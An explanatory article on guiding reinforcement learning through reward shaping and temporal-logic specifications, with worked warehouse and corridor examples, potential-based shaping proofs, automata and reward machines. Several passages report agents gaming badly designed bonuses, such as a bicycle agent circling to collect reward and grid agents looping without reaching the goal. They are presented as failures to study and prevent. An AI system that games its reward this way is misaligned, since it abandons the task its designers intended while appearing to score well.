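# Formal specification and reward shaping as ways to guide reinforcement learning

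## What a reinforcement learning agent is told, and in what form

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, and receives a number that scores the result. The designer, who decides how the scoring works, has two main ways of guiding what the agent learns. Reward shaping adds numerical rewards that help the agent along. Formal specification uses a logical formula that is true of successful behaviour and false of everything else. Both start from the same model of an agent and its surroundings.

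### States, policies and returns

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Take a warehouse robot that must collect a box at A, deliver it to B and never enter area O. The floor is a grid of cells, and the robot picks up the box on reaching A and puts it down on reaching B. A state consists of the robot's cell and whether it is carrying the box. The actions are moves north, south, east and west. The probabilities account for mishaps, such as a wheel slipping and sending the robot into a neighbouring cell.

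"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This is why the state has an entry for the box. If the state recorded only the robot's cell, a robot halfway across the floor would be in the same state whether or not it had picked up the box.

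A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a run. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy can produce many runs. The agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement as a simulator, or the physical robot, with two functions. One resets the system to a starting state, and the other carries out an action and returns the next state. By trying the same action in the same state many times, the agent can estimate how often each outcome follows.

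Each step also brings a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later ones scaled down:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.91 to the return, and the same reward on the hundredth step adds about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Discounting also makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement with training. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand. The standard aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all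 the runs the policy could produce.

### The warehouse task as rewards

The task reward is the reward the designer uses to judge the agent. For the warehouse, a natural choice is 1 when the robot delivers the box, −1 each time it enters O and 0 on every other step, with the run ending at delivery. This reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Standard learning algorithms require a Markovian reward.

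The size of the penalty determines which route is best. Suppose the short route delivers the box on the tenth step but passes so close to O that in 5% of runs the robot clips a corner of it on the fifth step and then carries on. The long route takes twenty steps and never comes near O. With γ = 0.99, the long route has an expected return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.826. The short route has 0.99⁹ − 0.05 × 0.99⁴, about 0.865, so the best policy takes it and enters O in an average of one in twenty deliveries. If the penalty rises from 1 to 2, the short route's return falls to about 0.817 and the long route becomes best. The penalty turns "never enter O" into a trade-off against speed, and the designer has to guess how large it should be.

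These rewards are also sparse, meaning that almost every step gives a reward of 0 and the robot gets no sign of progress until it first reaches B with the box. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward exactly matching the true measure of success is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and can be hard to learn from. Until the first delivery, every policy that stays out of O has received a total reward of 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing among them.

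The time to the first delivery depends on the layout. In a bad case, only one sequence of twenty moves works, and the first wrong move ends the run. A robot choosing among the four directions at random would then succeed about once in 4²⁰ (roughly a trillion) runs. Better exploration methods help, but even the best general-purpose ones must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, which can be impractical in a large environment (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, 2022).

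### The warehouse task as a formula

Logic lets the designer state the task without choosing any numbers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, which is awkward to express as rewards because the resulting function is hard for people to read and may not match the true objective.

Formulas start from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in a given state. The warehouse needs three of them: "at A", "at B" and "in O". Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for the order of events. Alechina and Logan, in their lecture *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, define four, which apply to a run from some step onward:

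- next p (written X p): p is true at the following step.
- eventually p (F p): p is true now or at some later step.
- always p (G p): p is true now and at every later step.
- p until q (p U q): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

We can define "eventually" and "always" using "until". "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

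The warehouse task is then "eventually (at A and eventually at B), and always not in O", or F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬O in symbols. The nesting fixes the order, because the inner "eventually" starts from the moment the robot is at A. The flatter formula "eventually at A and eventually at B" would also be true of a robot that went to B first, then to A, and delivered nothing. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses the same nesting for a robot that must visit three places in sequence and avoid a dangerous fourth.

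LTL formulas apply to runs that never end, so here a robot that has finished its delivery stays at B forever. The table below evaluates four formulas on six short runs, where "floor" means any cell outside A, B and O.

| Run | Eventually at B | Always not in O | (Not at B) until at A | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor, A, floor, B, B, … | true | true | true | true |
| floor, A, O, B, B, … | true | false | true | false |
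| floor, B, floor, A, floor, B, B, … | true | true | false | true |
| floor, B, floor, floor, … | true | true | false | false |
| floor, A, floor, floor, … | false | true | true | false |
| floor, floor, floor, … | false | true | false | false |

The third run includes a wasted trip to B before the pickup, but it still satisfies the task formula, which doesn't rule out an early visit. In the last run the robot never goes to B, yet "(not at B) until at A" is false because "until" requires its second half, "at A", to become true at some point. "Always" and "eventually" also differ in a way that matters for learning. One step in O makes "always not in O" false, but no finite amount of wandering can show that "eventually at B" is false.

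A formula is true or false of a single run. To score a policy, the designer uses its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run of that policy makes the formula true. The aim is then to find the policy that maximizes this probability. The short route past O has a satisfaction probability of 0.95 and the long one has 1, so the long route scores higher, and the designer has no penalty to tune. But a route of two thousand steps would also score 1, so a designer who cares about speed has to add that to the formula, for instance as a time limit.

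A formula does not solve the problem of sparse feedback either. As Brozovich and colleagues note, a true-or-false verdict on a whole run is about as sparse as feedback can be, and it makes early training especially hard.

### Stating the task and helping the agent learn it

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that the usual way of writing rewards conflates task specification (what the agent should accomplish) with reward shaping (which rewards will help it learn). Their example is also a warehouse robot, which must move boxes without collisions. Its designer has to choose when to give rewards, how large the reward for a successful move should be relative to the penalty for a crash, and how finely to reward partial progress. Any of these choices can affect both how fast the robot learns and which behaviour counts as best, so a designer who adjusts a number to speed up training may change the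 task without noticing.

A shaping reward, in the strict sense, is an extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward during training to speed up learning. In the warehouse, it might be a small bonus for each step that brings the robot closer to A and, after the pickup, closer to B. A bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the discounted change in a potential, which is a number assigned to each state. Bonuses that a designer makes up during training have no such guarantee.

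Sutton and Barto advise against putting hints into the task reward. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them while losing the game. They suggest putting prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is.

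In practice, designers also choose rewards to speed up learning. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, looking for one that led to good performance on the true measure of success and let the algorithm learn quickly. They also point out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own rule later in the same book, where they add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

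Booth and colleagues study a small grid world in which a few reward values both define the task and guide learning. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Success is measured by the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. An earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, on a version of this world, found that the best-performing reward function gave 1.0 when the agent was thirsty but not hungry, 0.5 when it was neither, −0.01 when it was only hungry and −0.05 when it was both. The measure of success does not include thirst, but the gap between −0.01 and −0.05 gives the agent a hint that drinking is worthwhile even before it has eaten.

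Designers often add constraints to the same sum as the task reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a navigation reward that adds a small bonus for progress, a final reward for reaching the goal, and weighted terms for unwanted behaviour such as being in lava. If the weights are too low, the agent ignores the constraints, and if they are too high, it neglects the goal. Someone reading the function cannot easily tell which terms define success and which only help the agent learn.

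A formula separates the definition of success from the guidance given in training, at least in principle. The designer can change the training rewards as often as necessary and still judge each resulting policy by the same measure, its probability of satisfying the formula. The separation is less clean inside the learning algorithm, because most methods convert the formula into rewards, and that conversion involves choices about guidance. The conversion usually uses an automaton, a finite set of memory states that tracks progress through the formula.

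### Tactics

Designers often know something about how to do the task, and a tactic is guidance based on that knowledge, such as an order of subgoals or a manoeuvre for a particular situation. For the warehouse robot, one tactic is "fetch the box by the east aisle, because the west one is usually blocked", and another is "if a forklift comes the other way, back up to the last junction and let it pass".

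The objective is to get the box from A to B. Never entering O is a constraint, which the robot must keep whatever else it gains. A tactic is an instruction that a run can ignore and still be a complete success, so the designer would be satisfied with a run that delivered the box and stayed out of O but disregarded the tactic. An instruction to avoid the west aisle may be a tactic, but it is a constraint if the aisle's floor cannot bear the robot's weight, because the designer would not be satisfied with a run that ignored it.

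Neither the wording nor the logic therefore settles the matter, since "(not at A) until in the east aisle" is the right formula in both cases. LTL can express tactics, and *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) uses it only for that, to describe agents' strategies. But if the designer joins a tactic to the task formula with "and", a safe delivery by the west aisle counts as a failure. A bonus for using the east aisle is less strict, but the agent may collect the bonus and fail to reach the goal, a risk that Sutton and Barto describe in chess.

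Shaped rewards and formulas can be compared on rigour, expressiveness, and how well they let a designer pass on tactics without turning them into goals or prohibitions. Rigour concerns what anyone can prove about the trained policy, and expressiveness concerns which objectives and constraints a designer can state.

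## Reward shaping and the condition for leaving the goal unchanged

The standard example of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes its account of the first attempts, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half.

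### A corridor where circling pays

The same thing happens in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell forward or back at each step. It gets a task reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The straight route reaches cell 4 on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and every other route has a lower return.

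Now the designer adds a shaping reward of 0.5 for every step forward. The straight route earns four bonuses and the task reward:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 ≈ 2.45

An agent that walks to cell 3 and then steps back and forth between cells 3 and 2 earns three bonuses on the way, and after that another on every second step forever:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.5 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + …) ≈ 3.08

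The best policy under these rewards never reaches the goal. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

Shrinking the bonus can make the straight route best again, but the size required depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must fall below about 0.27. With 0.99, it must fall below about 0.02, because distant bonuses keep nearly all their value. Subtracting 0.5 for each step back works better, because a loop contains as many steps back as forward, but discounting stops the two from cancelling exactly. An agent that steps from cell 0 to cell 1 and back gains 0.5 and then loses only 0.9 × 0.5, so each round trip still has a net gain of 0.05.

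### Bonuses computed from a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that removes the flaw. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following shaping reward whenever action a takes the agent from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor of the task itself. In the corridor, let the potential be 0.5 times the cell number, except at the goal, where it is 0. The shaping rewards are then:

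| Cell | Potential | Step forward | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.35 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.50 | −0.60 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | – | – |

The shaping rewards on the straight route add up to 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.81 × 0.35 − 0.729 × 1.50, which is exactly 0. Adding the task reward gives a return of 0.73, the same as before shaping. The looping agent collects about 1.09 on its way to cell 3 and then loses a little on every circuit. Over an endless run those losses add up to about 1.09, so its return is 0 and the straight route is best again.

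The proof for the general case follows the same bookkeeping. Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term goes to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. Every run from s₀ therefore collects the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The gaps between policies don't change either, which is why, as Klassen remarks, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

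Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward when the agent enters a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. Single steps can still earn positive shaping rewards, and so can whole loops if the potentials are negative, as they are when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a two-step loop from a state with potential −2 back to the same state earns (1 − 0.81) × 2 = 0.38. But the loop delays the rest of the run by two steps, which reduces the value of its shaping rewards from 2 to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the total is 2 with or without the loop.

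### Other forms of bonus

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any bonus that lacks the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The reasoning is easiest to follow for runs that end. If, from each state, every route to the end of the run collected the same discounted bonus, the designer could set the state's potential to minus that amount, and the bonus would have the potential form. So if a bonus lacks that form, two routes from some state to the end must collect different totals. Suppose the agent must choose between those two routes, and the task reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference. The bonus then outweighs the task reward, and the agent takes the wrong route.

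This result applies when the designer knows nothing about the environment's probabilities or task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people often misread the result as a claim that only potential-based shaping is useful. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a forward bonus of 0.2 is harmless. The same bonus is not safe in every environment, so the designer needs to know the corridor to tell that it is harmless there.

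Many exploration methods reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Such a bonus depends on the agent's history, so a fixed potential over states cannot express it, but it can be corrected to leave the goal unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes a correction by Forbes and colleagues called Generalized Reward Matching, which applies to tasks whose runs end. It subtracts every bonus later in the same run, scaled up to offset the discounting in between. The set of best policies does not change if each bonus is fully subtracted by the end of the run, and never before the agent has received it. Another correction from the same group uses the agent's estimates of future reward to adjust the bonus at each step. It kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on the hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the earlier corrections did no better than unshaped exploration, but its guarantee assumes that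 training eventually settles on stable policies.

Without such structure, a bonus that looks harmless can change the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about rewards that a language model writes. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer runs. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that problem but can still change which run is best. In the corridor, a one-off bonus of 1 for looking into a side room next to cell 0 would give a run with that two-step detour a return of about 1.59, more than twice that of the straight route.

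### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping also has a simple interpretation in terms of what the agent learns. Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action taken in s part of the way towards r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′).

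Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with each Q-value raised by the potential of its state. If the shaped learner's Q-values all start at 0, it receives a shaping reward of 0.4 for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 in the corridor, so its estimate is off by 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.4. The unshaped learner receives no reward for this step, but its Q-values start at 0.5 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, so its estimate is also off by 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners always make identical corrections if they have the same experiences.

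They will also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, since the potential shifts the Q-values of all actions in that state by the same amount. This covers the usual rules, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value, or doing so most of the time and acting at random otherwise. Wiewiora therefore recommends skipping the shaping rewards and initializing the Q-table with the potentials when a task is small enough for a table. Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial estimates instead of the reward also describes potential-based shaping.

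The equivalence helps explain why a wrong potential does no lasting damage, since experience gradually overwrites the initial estimates. It also shows that a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a single goal region, finding the goal for the first time can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial Q-values are below the true ones. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the number of steps is only polynomial, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried.

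Bahrpeyma warns against applying the result too broadly. Wiewiora proved it for tabular Q-learning and noted that it extends to closely related methods. It does not necessarily hold for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their value estimates.

### Where runs end

In a run that stops, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer shrinks to zero. It depends on where and when the run ended, and therefore on what the agent did. The usual solution is to give every terminal state a potential of 0, like the goal in the corridor.

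In the corridor, a nonzero potential on a state that ends the run can change the best policy. Suppose a door in cell 0 leads to a dead end that stops the run and gives no reward, and the designer has given the dead end a potential of 1. An agent that walks through the door collects a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and no later step cancels it. Reaching the goal returns 0.73, so the best policy under shaping is to leave through the door. With a potential of 0 on the dead end, leaving returns 0, and heading for the goal is better. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a nonzero potential on terminal states changes the policy the agent learns, and adds that a designer who lets the agent learn its potential must explicitly set it to zero there.

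Researchers treat time limits differently. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also set the potential to 0 in the last state before a time limit stops training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the normal potential there, arguing that the agent has not reached a true end state. With their limit of 324 steps and discount factor of 0.99, the discounted final potential left in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps and the same discount factor, it could be as much as 82%.

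### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise a potential as they, or the agent, learn more about the task. The earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out to remove. Their shaping reward uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives in the next:

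F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The index k counts training steps. Suppose the designer doubles all the potentials in the corridor just as the agent enters cell 2, whose potential rises from 1 to 2. If the agent received 0.9 × 1 on arrival, it would lose 2 on leaving, and the two amounts would not cancel. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule it receives 0.9 × 2, which cancels the discounted loss of 2 one step later. The sum telescopes as before, so the ranking of policies does not change. Müller and Kudenko note that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of initial Q-values can reproduce a potential that changes later.

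The rule becomes delicate when an algorithm trains on stored experience. Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each of them many times. Suppose the buffer holds a step from cell 1 to cell 2, recorded with a shaping reward of 0.4 before the potentials doubled. There are three ways to handle it:

- If the algorithm keeps the 0.4, the shaping rewards still cancel along the original run, but each training batch now mixes rewards from different versions of the potential.
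- If it recomputes both terms, the reward becomes 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, which is correct for the new potential. The next revision will make it out of date, so the agent is learning from a series of slightly different problems.
- If it updates only the arrival term, the reward becomes 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3. This matches neither version of the potential, and no guarantee applies.

Bahrpeyma uses this distinction to question a recent claim. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a method that learns and repeatedly improves a potential during training, using the judgements of a model that interprets images. The paper cites Devlin and Kudenko for the guarantee. According to Bahrpeyma, the method also recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer, but the published description does not make clear whether it refreshes both terms or only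 one. Refreshing only one would break the guarantee. Refreshing both would give the fixed-potential form at each moment, which alone does not establish Devlin and Kudenko's result. The review found no controlled study of which way of storing the rewards works best.

### When shaping speeds up learning

All these guarantees concern which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment and so slow learning by any amount.

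Ng and colleagues suggested that the potential of each state should approximate its optimal value, which is the return the agent would get from there by acting as well as possible. In the corridor these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. With those potentials, every step forward earns a total reward of 0 and every step back earns less than 0, so the agent can judge each action without waiting to see whether it leads to the goal. A designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In a grid without walls, Ng and colleagues based the estimate on the number of moves to the goal, adjusted for the chance that a move goes astray, and reported substantial reductions in learning time.

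Shaping can fail to help even when the potential is the optimal value function. Müller and Kudenko used this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. When these started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. With initial values of 1, every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to test them all, often repeatedly. With initial values of −1, a mediocre first action can end up with a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it.

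They showed that Q-learning's first update raises its estimate of an action only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value. If γ is 0.95 and the initial Q-values are 1, a step towards the goal must earn more than 0.05 for its estimate to rise. The designer can meet this condition by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts the shaping rewards for all steps between those states by the same amount. In a further gridworld experiment, only the constant that matched the initial Q-values led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. On the Mountain Car task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and the reward is −1 at every step, neural-network agents learned best with the constant that cancelled the −1.

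The shift cannot apply to terminal states, whose potential must stay at 0, so it changes the agent's reward for ending an episode. In the gridworld with a penalty of 1 per step, it made ending an episode anywhere very attractive, including by running out of time. Some training runs then got stuck, with the agent repeatedly returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

Müller and Kudenko also discuss a problem with potentials that rise gradually. In a corridor of twenty cells, with a potential of 0.5 times the cell number, a step forward from cell n gives a shaping reward of 0.45 − 0.05n. This is negative from cell 10 onwards, although the agent is moving towards the goal. Stepping back gives an even lower reward, so the two actions are still ranked correctly, but an agent whose Q-values start at 0 will at first rate the forward step below any action it has not tried. They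 found that potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal reduce the problem.

The most direct recent evidence on distance-based potentials comes from Khabibullaev and Dandekar. They ran 160 training runs on two navigation tasks in a 9-by-9 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A barrier with a single gap crossed the grid, a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. The agent saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training neural networks to act. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. As a control, some agents received the bicycle kind of bonus, which rewarded getting closer in a straight line and did not penalize moving away.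 Each score below is a success rate averaged over training, based on ten runs.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus for getting closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the twenty agents trained with the non-potential bonus learned either task, and nearly all of them ended up going in loops, like the bicycle. The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed to find the gap that the shortest path runs through. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit.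 On the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping helped little, and with the smaller view the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning.

These results fit the few theoretical findings on learning speed. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong, who measure how many decisions separate an action from an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment, not the whole environment. Gupta and colleagues proved that some shaped rewards reduce the number of samples an exploration method needs. Both results require the shaping to carry useful information about the task. But in one gridworld test, *RECREG* (2026) found that a potential computed from an automaton destabilized learning, while another form of shaping improved it.

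### Side effects during training

Shaping can make an agent do worse during training even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the potentials were negative and the terminal potential was 0, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to 0 and gave a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, dying gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole run the shaping rewards balance out and death is never the best choice, but an agent that has only begun to learn has not yet discovered that. With the larger view, 53% of training runs through the grid in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so it does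 not prevent crashes during training, which can damage a real robot.

Standard training methods also depart from the conditions of the proof. The proof concerns the discounted return of a whole run, while PPO learns from individual rewards and sums over short stretches. Many implementations also divide rewards by a running estimate of their scale. When that estimate drifts, the shaping reward the agent receives on entering a state no longer exactly matches the amount it loses on leaving. Bahrpeyma adds that normalizing the combined reward can change the relative weight of the task reward and the shaping, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

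Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the wall task with the smaller view. The agents in those runs went in loops until time ran out. With negative potentials, an agent that stands still receives a small positive reward at every step. In the failed runs, these rewards added up until a timed-out run had a higher total before discounting (2.51 to 2.77) than a successful one (2.11 to 2.14). The researchers then shifted the potential so that standing still gave a small negative reward, but two of ten runs still never learned, while every unshaped run did. They suggest that the network may have estimated shaped returns poorly from a small view, or that reward normalization distorted the scale of the shaping, but they tested neither explanation.

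## Turning a formula into a reward

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a numerical reward at every step, but a formula alone doesn't provide one, so shaping has no task reward to add to. To create one, the designer usually defines when each proposition is true and uses a program to compile the formula into an automaton. The agent observes the automaton's current state in addition to its usual input, and receives a reward when the automaton accepts the run as satisfying the formula.

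### Labels and automaton states

At each step, a labelling function returns the label, which is the set of propositions that are true. In the warehouse, the label is "at A" in cell A, "at B" in cell B, "in O" anywhere in area O, and empty elsewhere. Where positions are continuous, a proposition can be defined by a threshold. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) defines each proposition as true when a function of the state is greater than zero. For "at B", the function could be half a metre minus the robot's distance from the centre of B.

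The automaton takes one label per step as input and has no access to the cells. The same formula and automaton therefore work in a different warehouse once someone writes a labelling function for that warehouse.

Each state of the automaton stands for what remains of the task. The warehouse needs four, and the table gives the next state for each label:

| Current state | What remains | Floor | At A | At B | In O |
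|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking A | reach A, then B, and stay out of O | Seeking A | Seeking B | Seeking A | Failed |
| Seeking B | reach B and stay out of O | Seeking B | Seeking B | Done | Failed |
| Done | nothing | – | – | – | – |
| Failed | success is no longer possible | – | – | – | – |

"Done" and "failed" have no next states because the run ends there. If the robot kept driving after the delivery, a later step into O would still make "always not in O" false, so the automaton would need a move from "done" to "failed".

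A designer could draw this automaton by hand, but longer formulas need software. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, describes a two-stage translation. A tool first converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has exactly one next state for each label, and a second program then attaches rewards to the moves. This works for formulas that a finite run can settle and for versions of LTL that apply to finite runs. In the worst case, the first stage is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Camacho and colleagues note that existing tools such as Spot work well in practice.

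### Two runs through the automaton

Suppose the robot knows only which cell it is in and has no sensor for the box. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches "done" and 0 on every other step. Both runs below start on the floor with the automaton in "seeking A".

| Run | Step | Robot enters | Automaton moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | B | Seeking A → Seeking A | 0 |
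| Good | 2 | floor | Seeking A → Seeking A | 0 |
| Good | 3 | A | Seeking A → Seeking B | 0 |
| Good | 4 | floor | Seeking B → Seeking B | 0 |
| Good | 5 | B | Seeking B → Done | 1 |
| Bad | 1 | floor | Seeking A → Seeking A | 0 |
| Bad | 2 | A | Seeking A → Seeking B | 0 |
| Bad | 3 | O | Seeking B → Failed | 0 |

The agent receives no penalty for entering O in the bad run, but it can no longer get the reward of 1, because no label leads out of "failed".

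In the good run the robot enters B twice, earning 0 the first time and 1 the second. If it enters from the same cell with the same move both times, a reward that depends only on the latest cell, action and next cell can't give both values. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the agent must go to a place and then return to the start. The right reward for a step along the path depends on which way the agent should be heading, and a Markovian reward can't depend on that.

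The automaton state supplies the missing memory. If a state is now a pair, the robot's cell s and the automaton state u, then entering B from "seeking A" and entering B from "seeking B" are different transitions and can have different rewards. The pairs also form an ordinary MDP, called the product of the environment and the automaton. When the robot takes action a, the probability of moving from the pair (s, u) to the pair (s′, u′) is:

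- P(s′ | s, a), the environment's own probability, if u′ is the automaton's next state from u on the label of s′
- 0 for every other u′

Both the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so any standard learning algorithm can run on the product. The "carrying the box" entry in the original description of the warehouse served the same purpose as the automaton state. A designer had to think of that entry, but the compiler derives the automaton's states from the formula.

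A policy for the product chooses an action for each pair of cell and automaton state. To use it, the robot runs the automaton as it drives, as *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. After each move, it updates the automaton state and looks up the action for the new pair. The drawback is that the learning problem gets larger. On a floor of 100 cells, the robot has to choose an action for 200 pairs, and a formula that needs 50 unfinished automaton states would raise that to 5,000.

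The policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, because discounting favours quick deliveries over reliable ones.

### Reward machines

An automaton only accepts or rejects, but a designer may also want to give rewards along the way. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe an automaton that also outputs a reward at every step. They introduced the idea at a conference in 2018 and published the longer account in a journal in 2022. In a simple reward machine, each move between machine states has a fixed reward, as in the warehouse. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies.

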